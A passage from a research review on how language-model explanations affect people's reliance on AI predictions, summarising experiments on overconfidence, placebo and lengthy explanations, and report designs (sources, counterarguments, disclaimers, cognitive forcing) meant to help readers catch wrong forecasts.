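Showing people that the separate judgments from the photos and the data conflicted changed almost nothing, although the researchers had expected it to make people more careful. When the two judgments agreed, people accepted more of the correct advice (80% instead of 71%) but also more of the wrong advice (75% instead of 63%). Agreement was not a sign of reliability, because the advice was right equally often whether or not the judgments matched.

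Participants may have treated agreement as independent confirmation, even though both judgments came from the same model, but the researchers didn't test why agreement had such an effect. The possibility matters for written reports, which may present a chart, a narrative and a summary as separate support for a prediction when all three come from one analysis.

These participants could have reached 75% accuracy by following all the advice, so relying on it more made them more accurate whether or not they could spot errors.

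### Studies in which explanations helped

Explanations have also produced better results. The circuit-board figures that participants read in the study by Truss and colleagues come from an experiment by Senoner and colleagues with manufacturing inspectors. According to the generated text, heatmaps raised the inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and on sound products) from 88.6% to 96.3%, and their detection of faulty products from 82.0% to 93.0%. If these are averages for the same inspectors, accuracy on sound products also rose, from 95.2% to 99.6%, so the inspectors weren't simply rejecting more products.

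The task probably contributed to this success. A heatmap on a circuit board shows an inspector where to look, and the inspector can then check whether a component is missing or damaged. Someone judging a student's chance of passing can use the record to confirm a narrative's claim that the student had few absences, but can't check whether the student will pass. The figures also don't establish that the inspectors became better at recognising the model's mistakes. If the model was very accurate, following it more often could have improved their results on both faulty and sound products.

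The participants also differed in experience. Factory inspectors know what a damaged board looks like, while most participants in the loan and student experiments had no special training. But more expertise doesn't always mean more benefit. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research on medical images in which more detailed outputs helped less experienced people most. People may gain most when they know enough to check an explanation but can still learn from it.

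Truss and colleagues also cite a radiology study in which explanations from a language model improved diagnoses. They describe the comparison in two ways, once as no help from a language model and once as ordinary model outputs. The improvement would show that the explanations themselves were useful only if the comparison was with ordinary outputs, because otherwise it could have come from the model's answers. Marusich and colleagues mention an experiment at an art festival in which explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms. They suggest that the value of explanations may depend on the task.

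In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, explanations raised relative AI reliance but did not cause the sharp fall in self-reliance that they caused with loan applications.

The information in an explanation can also matter. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance on incorrect answers in particular. Such inconsistencies are useful when they occur more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. In the used-car study, by contrast, the researchers deliberately made agreement between the judgments useless as a sign of correctness. Marusich and some of the same colleagues had earlier found that information about a model's uncertainty improved people's decisions compared with predictions alone. Uncertainty can vary with the chance of an error, whereas GPT-4o wrote narratives supporting every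 prediction, right or wrong.

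## Why fluent text can raise confidence in wrong predictions

Generated explanations often lead people to accept wrong predictions along with correct ones, but experiments on people's decisions rarely show why. Readers may treat any explanation as a sign of care, or a long one as a sign of knowledge. A plausible reason may make a strange input look normal. Any explanation, whatever its content, may also make readers less demanding in general.

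Lukassen and colleagues tested some of these possibilities in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using 2,730 judgments on forecasts for 60 weeks at the house near Paris. Two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, made all the judgments in place of human readers.

### Five tests with simulated readers

Each language model wrote a text about every forecast, using a method that had scored highly for quality in the study of 660 explanations. The same two models then simulated readers with a limited background in machine learning. These simulated readers received the forecast, the feature values and, in most conditions, the SHAP values and the forecaster's usual error. Some also received one of the texts. After each task, they rated their confidence in their own answer from 1 to 5.

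| Task | Accuracy without / with text | Confidence without / with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% / 39.2% | 3.81 / 3.92 |
| The same task, with a placebo text as an extra comparison | 45.0% / 47.9% | 3.81 / 3.95 |
| Predict how the forecast would move if three features changed | 53.3% / 57.9% | 3.97 / 4.00 |
| Study five past forecasts, with or without texts, then estimate the error of a new one | 36.4% / 40.5% | 3.57 / 3.57 |
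| Decide whether a forecast is reliable, when half have altered inputs | 62.5% / 56.7% | 3.90 / 3.94 |

In the first four tasks, the texts made no statistically detectable difference to accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that high-quality explanations don't improve task performance, but their intervals are too wide to rule out a useful improvement. The last column below takes a forecast that readers would judge correctly half the time without a text, and gives the range of results with one:

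| Task | Odds ratio for the text (95% interval) | Chance of a right answer with text |
|---|---|---|
| Error size | 0.83 (0.47 to 1.48) | 32% to 60% |
| Error size, placebo test | 1.24 (0.68 to 2.28) | 40% to 70% |
| Changed features | 1.37 (0.79 to 2.37) | 44% to 70% |
| Learning from examples | 1.86 (0.75 to 4.61) | 43% to 82% |

The researchers had also decided to conclude "practically no effect" only if at least 95% of the estimated probability lay between odds ratios of 0.84 and 1.20. In these four tests, only 13% to 35% did. The results rule out very large benefits in most of the tasks, but they don't show that the texts were useless. Collecting more judgments on the same 60 weeks would help only a little, because those weeks all come from one house and one forecaster.

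Even the small drop in the first task may be unrelated to understanding, because the scoring counted every answer without a readable confidence rating as wrong (38 of 240 with a text and 13 of 120 without). If these answers are excluded, accuracy is 46.5% with a text and 46.7% without one.

The error-size task was also very hard. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 had errors between 5% and 15%, so a reader who always chose that category would have been right 48.3% of the time. The simulated readers did worse than this in every condition of the first two tests, perhaps partly because their prompt warned them against choosing a "safe" middle answer. The texts put into words SHAP values and error figures that the readers already had, so they could help readers use that evidence but gave them no new evidence.

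### The presence of a text

In the placebo test, some readers received a text about the wrong week. If only the content matters, this text should raise confidence much less than one about the right week.

| Text | Accuracy | Average confidence | DeepSeek-R1's confidence | GPT-4o's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 | 3.62 | 4.00 |
| About this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
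| About another week | 45.8% | 3.90 | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Lukassen and colleagues infer that the presence of a text raised confidence, whatever it contained. The averages fit this, but the two language models differed. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose by 0.28 with the right text and by only 0.09 with the wrong text (the placebo), while GPT-4o's rose only with the placebo. Overall, the increase was statistically significant with the right text and just short of significance with the placebo, but the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

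The placebo text described another week, but it could still give correct information about the forecaster because every prompt included the same error figures. It could also contain general advice to trust the forecast. A stricter placebo would leave out anything about reliability.

The confidence rating in this test applies to the reader's answer, not to the forecast. A reader who is certain that a forecast is off by more than 30% would give a rating of 5, so higher ratings don't necessarily mean more trust in the forecaster.

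In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people practised chess puzzles with a program that recommended moves. One group received no explanations, another received almost empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved puzzles without help. Scores fell by 21% after the almost empty explanations and by 7% after none, but rose by 2% after useful ones. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups. The final comparison covered only 70 people, after the researchers had removed many unfinished or careless attempts.

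The second study, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 participants choose the best age for people to claim US Social Security benefits:

| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.52 years |

People who received empty explanations learned less than those who received useful ones, but the two groups' satisfaction with the program differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale.

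However, neither study found that people were more satisfied with an empty explanation than with none, although the researchers had predicted this both times. This casts some doubt on the idea that any text raises confidence, but satisfaction isn't the same as confidence in a prediction. The earlier work on trust that Shymanski and colleagues cite is mixed. In one small study, empty explanations raised trust about as much as real ones, but in another they did so only when people thought a human had written them.

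### The length of a text

The evidence on length is stronger and comes from human participants. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer to a question was right. For 179 of them, the researchers varied the explanation. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the language model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

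People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at recognising the correct ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

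The language models' explanations conveyed less about which answers were likely to be wrong than the models' internal probabilities did. Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 or 0.60. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to check the explanations. When participants replaced a model's answer to a multiple-choice question with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

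Longer explanations contain more reasons as well as more words, so the experiment can't show which raised confidence. Either way, someone who can't check the reasons can judge them only by how convincing they seem.

People can also use fluent explanations to deceive deliberately. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave more than 200 people explanations written to make wrong outputs convincing. Participants reported almost as much trust in these outputs as in correct ones with ordinary explanations. They were more vulnerable on hard questions. Their trust in each output depended mainly on its explanation and carried over little from one question to the next.

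### How a faithful text can make a strange input look normal

In the fifth electricity test, Lukassen and colleagues replaced the previous seven weeks' consumption with values far outside the normal range. They set the latest week to about 51 kWh in the colder months, a fifth below the lowest recorded value, and to about 328 kWh in the warmer months, a fifth above the highest. They then reran the forecaster and SHAP, and had the language models write new texts.

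The invented household forecast of 195 kWh shows what can go wrong. Suppose a faulty meter reports last week's use as 51 kWh instead of 210:

1. The forecaster accepts the number. A model made of decision trees treats 51 kWh much like the lowest values in its training data, so it returns an ordinary-looking forecast, say 125 kWh.
2. SHAP divides up the forecast. From the base value of 170 kWh, last week's use takes off 48, the week of the year adds 9 and the public holiday takes off 6. The contributions add up to 125 exactly, as they would for any input. Nothing in the table indicates whether the forecaster has ever dealt with a value like 51.
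3. The language model receives this table along with the forecaster's usual error, which comes from weeks with normal inputs. The prompt asks why the forecast is 125 kWh, and the table supplies a ready answer.
4. The householder reads that low use last week brought the forecast down, and that forecasts are typically off by about 21 kWh. Both statements agree with the information in the prompt.

The 51 kWh figure should have made the householder suspicious, but the text presents it as a reason to believe the forecast. The low input and the low forecast seem to support each other, but they agree only because the forecaster calculated the forecast from the input. The usual error is also misleading, because nobody measured it on inputs like these.

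The simulated readers had to label each forecast reliable or unreliable, and their prompt defined unreliable forecasts as those with unusual inputs. They caught 30% of the altered cases without a text and 15% with one. DeepSeek-R1 accounted for most of the drop, falling from 55% to 29%. GPT-4o had little room to get worse, since it caught only 5% without a text and 0.8% with one.

The test measured whether readers recognised abnormal inputs, which isn't quite the same as recognising wrong forecasts. It counted every week with normal inputs as reliable, even the one in which the forecast was off by 80%.

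Lukassen and colleagues report that the texts presented the strange attribution values as if they made sense, even though the language models that wrote them contain a good deal of information about heating and seasons. The researchers suggest that the prompt may have been too narrow or too focused on SHAP, but they didn't test either explanation.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found a similar problem without any generated text. In its experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its estimates. One version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It badly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000.

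In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected such errors less than people who didn't. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It nearly disappeared in a fourth when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd input. Readers in both studies received a correct account of how a model had reached a bad estimate, although here the account was a formula rather than a story.

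### A higher threshold for rejecting a forecast

The texts in the electricity study may also have worked in a simpler way, by making readers less willing to reject any forecast. They reduced warnings about normal inputs as well as altered ones, from 5% to 1.7%. To separate the two explanations, signal detection theory measures discrimination with d′ and the reader's threshold with another number, c:

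c = −½ × [z(share of bad cases rejected) + z(share of good cases rejected)]

Here z is the same bell-curve conversion as in d′. A higher c means that a reader needs stronger signs of trouble before rejecting something. DeepSeek-R1's answers give these results:

| DeepSeek-R1 | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs rejected | 55% | 29% |
| Normal inputs rejected | 10% | 3% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.41 | 1.29 |
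| Threshold (c) | 0.58 | 1.19 |

The threshold doubled while discrimination barely changed. The small drop in d′ could be chance, since it depends on only ten rejected normal cases. GPT-4o rejected no normal cases, so its results can't be used for this calculation.

Lukassen and colleagues emphasise a significant interaction in which the texts made readers less accurate on altered inputs but not on normal ones. A higher threshold for rejecting forecasts would produce the same pattern, because a reader who calls more forecasts reliable will be right about more normal cases and wrong about more altered ones. The texts may still have helped readers explain away strange inputs, but the experiment can't distinguish this from a general reluctance to reject forecasts.

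Explanations can also make reviewers stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some came with a description of the checks that the recommending assistant had supposedly made. More detailed descriptions made the reviewers reject more correct recommendations, though two Claude models hardly changed. In the most affected model, the share rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The reviewers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail.

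These reviewers were told to check the claims against evidence, and they could always see a customer review that exposed the error. The electricity readers had no such help and had to recognise an abnormal number themselves. A long account may lead readers to check more when they can check it and to accept more when they can't, although no experiment has directly varied whether they can.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found that common types of explanation made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that systems that recommend an answer can lead people to require less evidence, even when overall accuracy stays about the same.

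### When more confidence is reasonable

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a mathematical model of advice-taking to show that leaning towards accepting the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make results worse when it is less accurate.

Half of the forecasts in the fifth electricity test had altered inputs, which would be extraordinary in ordinary use. Suppose that only 20 weeks in 1,000 have faulty inputs and that the simulated readers behave as they did in the test:

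| | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty weeks caught, out of 20 | 6 | 3 |
| False alarms, out of 980 normal weeks | 49 | 16 |

The texts prevent 33 false alarms but cause three missed faults. This is a good trade unless a missed fault does more than 11 times as much harm as a false alarm, which may not be true for a household budget but could easily be true for a hospital or a power grid.

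*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a general formula for the best threshold, which in simplified form is:

best threshold = (right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (harm of rejecting a right output ÷ harm of accepting a wrong one)

Before rejecting a forecast, a reader should require evidence that is much more likely if the forecast is wrong than if it is right. With 980 normal weeks and 20 faulty ones, the evidence should be 49 times as likely if accepting a bad forecast and rejecting a good one are equally harmful. This threshold falls to 4.9 if accepting a bad forecast is ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

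The way questions were selected seems to weaken some of the evidence for overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions evenly across levels of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of its multiple-choice questions correctly. People who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it on this set even if they were right about how accurate it is in general.

Lukassen and colleagues report that in the first electricity test, readers' confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 with the feature values alone to 3.90 with all the information, including a text. Confidence in right answers rose more, from 3.14 to 3.94. With the feature values alone, readers had been more confident when they were wrong, and the additional information removed that difference. Most of the overall rise came from the SHAP values and error figures, before the text was added.

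On the task with changed features, readers' confidence may even have been a better guide to their accuracy when they had a text, though the statistical evidence is weak. With a text, readers were right 24% of the time when they gave a confidence of 3 and 71% of the time when they gave a 5. Without one, they were right 41% and 56% of the time.

An experiment could separate reasonable confidence from misplaced confidence with these measurements:

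| Measurement | If the added confidence is reasonable | If it is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability that the output is right | Moves closer to the share that are right | Moves further away |
| Error figures alone, compared with error figures and a story | Both raise confidence equally | The story raises it further without improving calibration |
| A good and a poor model with equally fluent texts | Confidence rises mainly for the good model | Confidence rises for both |
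| Total harm from mistakes at the model's usual error rate | Falls | Rises |

Guo and colleagues calculate two losses that would help with the last of these, because they separate accepting too many or too few outputs from accepting the wrong ones.

The fifth electricity test allows a partial comparison between good and poor models, because the forecaster was far less dependable when its inputs were altered. The texts made the simulated readers more accepting in both cases. All the readers already had the error figures, so the texts gave them no new evidence that the forecaster was generally reliable. At best, the texts corrected excessive caution that would have been a problem in ordinary use. In the test, the readers already called 82.5% of the forecasts reliable when only half were, and the texts raised this to 91.7%.

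## Report designs intended to help readers recognise errors

A report that gives only reasons to believe a prediction does little to help readers notice when it is wrong. Designers have tried adding counterarguments, sources and warnings, and some designs make readers think before they see an output. A design that only makes readers more suspicious of everything does not help them tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

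### Reasons for and against

Someone who has just read a good argument for an answer may not think of the arguments against it, so a report could supply both. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested this with a language model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each person in the five groups of 25 judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

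| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 47.3% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 40.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 41.9% |

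Because half of the answers were wrong, the third column also follows from the accuracy of people's judgements:

wrong answers accepted = 100% + correct answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

With the paper's accuracy and recall (the share of correct answers accepted), this gives 47% for arguments on both sides, 58% for a one-sided argument and 53% for the answer alone. The paper itself reports a slightly higher figure, 54.2%, for the answer alone.

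The paper concludes that only the two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. But people who read the model's full reasoning were just as accurate (60.4%) as those who read two-sided explanations, and had the same gap between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. They differed mainly in accepting more answers, both correct and wrong.

The paper also concludes that one-sided arguments and reasoning traces increased false trust, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that definition, false trust was highest among participants who saw only the answer. The paper attributes this to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups had the same limitation.

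The sample is too small to be conclusive. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54% and 47% is about seven answers. A rough 95% interval for the difference between one-sided and two-sided arguments runs from 3 percentage points in favour of one-sided arguments to 25 in favour of two-sided arguments.

The content of the counterarguments also matters. In the paper's printed example, the model has solved an integral correctly. The reasons against its answer are mostly mistakes that someone might make, such as mishandling a substitution, with no sign that the model made them. A language model can write objections like these about any answer, so they may make readers more cautious, but they don't help them judge a particular answer. For the household forecast of 195 kWh, "the house used only 150 kWh in the same week last year" would be more useful than a generic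 objection such as "the weather could change".

Two-sided explanations also take longer to read, with up to 250 words on each side. Readers found them helpful for understanding the model's answer in 72% of responses, compared with 83% for one-sided explanations.

### Sources and contradictions

A link to a source gives readers something to check outside the explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible than the correct ones.

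| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone raised agreement with correct answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. Adding an explanation reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

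The benefit didn't come only from reading the sources, since 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the system was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for people who had no sources. People chose whether to click, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading, but even those who opened a source usually answered these questions incorrectly. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which readers can't take for granted elsewhere.

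Some wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves, which could alert readers to the error. One included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers hadn't introduced them deliberately, so something else about those three questions may have made people doubtful.

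A wrong prediction may not produce a contradiction, but software could look for conflicts and point them out, as Kim and colleagues suggest. For example, if the text describes last week's use as normal but the input table contains the lowest figure on record, the report should show the description and the figure together.

### Evidence on the same page

Readers are more likely to look at evidence if they can find it without leaving the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge a language model's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as its construction takes. Participants could open two evidence documents beside each verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

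The researchers also varied the explanation. All participants saw the model's verdict and a percentage for its certainty. One group also read why the model had reached its verdict, and another read about its uncertainty, including which passages in the evidence agreed or conflicted. A control group read no explanation.

| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
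|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Reliance didn't differ significantly between the three groups. All of them used far more correct verdicts than wrong ones. The evidence probably helped, but every group had it, so the experiment can't show how much. Participants could also choose to do more research, so a cautious participant could avoid a wrong verdict without recognising the error. This makes the figures hard to compare with those from experiments in which people must accept an answer or choose another.

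Written explanations made people far less likely to open all of the evidence, although some readers used the explanations to find faults. One participant wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this study, so its results on trust and reliance come from the same experiment.

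People used 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty, even though the researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness. A report should therefore include a certainty percentage only if someone has checked it against the model's actual error rate.

### Disclaimers and highlighted words

A disclaimer is the easiest way to encourage doubt. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes to advice from GPT-4o in an experiment with 400 people. One added a sentence reminding readers to verify the information. Another highlighted words the model had given a low probability. The third left out the conclusion, so readers had to work it out from the reasoning.

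Participants answered two logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, each time before and after seeing advice. These are the results for the logic questions where their first answer differed from the advice:

| Version of the advice | Followed useful advice | Refused unhelpful advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
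| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Without the conclusion | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The ratio divides the share of useful advice that people followed by the share of unhelpful advice that they followed, so a value of 1 means they did not distinguish between the two. Only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly. But Bo and colleagues made twelve such comparisons across the two tasks, and chance could easily produce one result this strong.

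The same disclaimer appeared on good and bad advice, so it could prompt readers to check the advice but couldn't help them distinguish good from bad. Readers can check advice on a logic question by rereading the argument. None of the changes improved the ratio for the jars, where people had little to check. That is discouraging for electricity forecasts, which are also numerical estimates. Bo and colleagues add that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every time, and their participants saw it only four times.

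Highlighting can mark a word as uncertain even when the fact is certain, because a language model may give a word a low probability when several synonyms would fit. People rated advice with highlighting as less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, their confidence also rose more after bad decisions about the advice than after good ones.

### Making readers think first

Leaving out the conclusion is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance so people have to think for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three other forms. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photos of meals. Some had to decide before seeing a suggestion from a simulated AI system that was right 75% of the time, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Comparison groups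 saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI system.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the suggestion was wrong, though people with no AI system still did much better in those cases. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%:

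(56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72

(57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67

The design seems to have reduced both overreliance and some useful reliance, a trade-off that may be worthwhile where wrong suggestions do serious harm. Participants also rated these systems as more complex.

Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three versions of it failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations in an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

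### Matching the explanation to the reader's trust

Most reports give every reader the same text, but sceptical and trusting readers tend to make opposite mistakes. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to rate their trust in an AI system from 0 to 10 after each of 30 decisions. Doctors accepted 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% at other times. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times.

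The researchers then adapted the explanations. If trust fell below 5, the system gave reasons for its next recommendation. If trust rose above 8, it gave reasons why the recommendation might be wrong. In one experiment, 60 people answered school science questions with help from Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older language model:

| Result | Same advice throughout | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
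| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points, so people seem to have become better at telling the two apart as well as changing how much they accepted. This gap is 100% minus the total the researchers calculated by adding the share of correct advice rejected to the share of wrong advice accepted. Everyone answered alone before seeing the advice, which is one kind of cognitive forcing, so the improvement was in addition to any benefit from that step.

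In experiments with a simulated AI system, showing the same explanations every time helped less, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions worse. A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced overreliance among people with high trust. The supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait, which may account for some of their effect.

These comparisons are imperfect because the explanations can change people's later trust, so the moments of low or high trust may involve different people and questions in each group. The improvements were smaller when the researchers included all the decisions on which people and the system initially disagreed.

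The design would also be hard to use in an ordinary report because people had to rate their trust after every decision and immediately learned whether the system had been right. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's interactions, their methods were poor at detecting when it was low or high. High trust isn't always a mistake, since it is appropriate when a model is very accurate. A system that selects arguments according to a reader's attitude could easily be used to manipulate people, so the researchers recommend telling people about it.

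### Explanations that readers can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the output. In the paper's maze example, someone told only that a route to the exit exists has to solve the maze to check, but if the program draws the route, they can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm that a route exists but can't rule one out, because a bad route doesn't prove that no good one exists.

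On this view, verifiability matters more than faithfulness to the model for a single decision, so even a faithful SHAP table may not help.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five, the explanations let people verify the AI's answers, and people working with AI did better than either alone. The explanations brought no clear benefit in the other 24. In three of those, people and AI together also did better than either alone, but they did so even without the explanations.

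The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known. They count written reasons as verifiable for quiz questions but not for logic problems, even though a careful reader can check the steps there too. *AI Watchdog* cites better evidence from five studies with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task.

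The designs above fit the argument to different degrees:

| Design | What readers could check | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Facts behind the answer | Good, although most people never clicked |
| Visible contradictions | Whether two statements conflict | Good, but based on three questions |
| Disclaimer | Nothing new | Partial: it helped only where people could recheck the logic |
| Cognitive forcing | Nothing new, but the photo was in front of them | Partial: people could check without help from the explanation |
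| Reasons for and against | Little, because few could solve the problems | Possible exception, with weak evidence |
| Explanations matched to trust | Some of the reasoning | Partial: the benefit also depended on timing |

The argument is more convincing if it covers everything a reader can check, including the original photo or question as well as the explanation. Readers also need a reason to check, which a disclaimer or a pause may provide.

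Nobody can verify an electricity forecast until the week is over. Fok and Weld accept that uncertain outcomes limit what explanations can do. Like Guo and colleagues, they would judge reliance by the information available at the time rather than by the outcome. A camera's automatic exposure is usually good, but experienced photographers override it in snow. A householder could likewise override the forecast if she knew in which kinds of week the forecaster does badly. She can also immediately check the meter reading that went into the forecast.

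### A one-page electricity report

Suppose again that a faulty meter reports last week's use as 51 kWh instead of 210, and the forecast for next week drops to 125 kWh. In the test with altered inputs by Lukassen and colleagues, narratives made simulated readers less likely to catch such cases. A better page might contain the following, with invented figures:

| Part of the page | What the householder reads | Tests so far |
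|---|---|---|
| Input warning | Please check your meter. Last week's reading was 51 kWh, and the model has never handled a week below 64 kWh. | None with a narrative |
| Forecast | Next week: 125 kWh, if the reading is correct. | None of this wording |
| Past error | There are no earlier weeks with such a low reading. In five other January weeks, the forecast missed by 12 to 41 kWh. | None in these experiments |
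| Reason for | Light weeks have often come before other light weeks. | One small, inconclusive study of exam answers |
| Reason against | The house used 190 kWh in the same week last year. The low reading is the main reason for the low forecast. | Same study |
| Link to the record | See all readings, past forecasts and the full analysis. | Sources helped with factual questions |

The warning comes first because the other parts depend on the reading. It's still only a proposal, although a similar message helped people in the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Those people saw a formula without a narrative explanation, so the result may not apply to a report with persuasive prose.

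A warning triggered by the data can be more informative than a disclaimer on every report. Suppose that 20 of a household's 1,000 weekly reports contain faulty readings. The warning appears on 15 of these, and on 25 reports whose readings are correct but unusual because the family was away. Of the 40 warnings, 15 (38%) therefore point to a fault. A disclaimer on all 1,000 reports would coincide with a fault only 2% of the time, so the householder would have little reason to keep reading it.

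The other five faults would go unnoticed. A reading of 120 kWh instead of 210 falls within the normal range, so a simple check would miss it. The check should also look for odd combinations of values, such as very low use in a cold week, because each value can be normal by itself. An all-clear message on the remaining pages would be risky because readers might take it as proof that the inputs were correct.

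The past errors have to come from comparable weeks, but there may be very few such weeks. The house near Paris had 60 test weeks, only a handful of them in January. Listing those errors individually, or giving their range, would be less misleading than an average that looks precise. If the data include no similar inputs, the page should make that clear instead of showing the usual error.

This is probably enough for a household budget. A grid operator might also have to enter an estimate before seeing the forecast. That takes longer and can make the operator rely less on correct forecasts, but the risk of missing a fault could justify both.

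The page itself should show the most important evidence, since many readers won't follow a link, and the reasons should be short so that people still look at the evidence. To test whether the page works as a whole, researchers could compare it with a version without the two reasons, include some faulty readings in both, and record which forecasts people accept.
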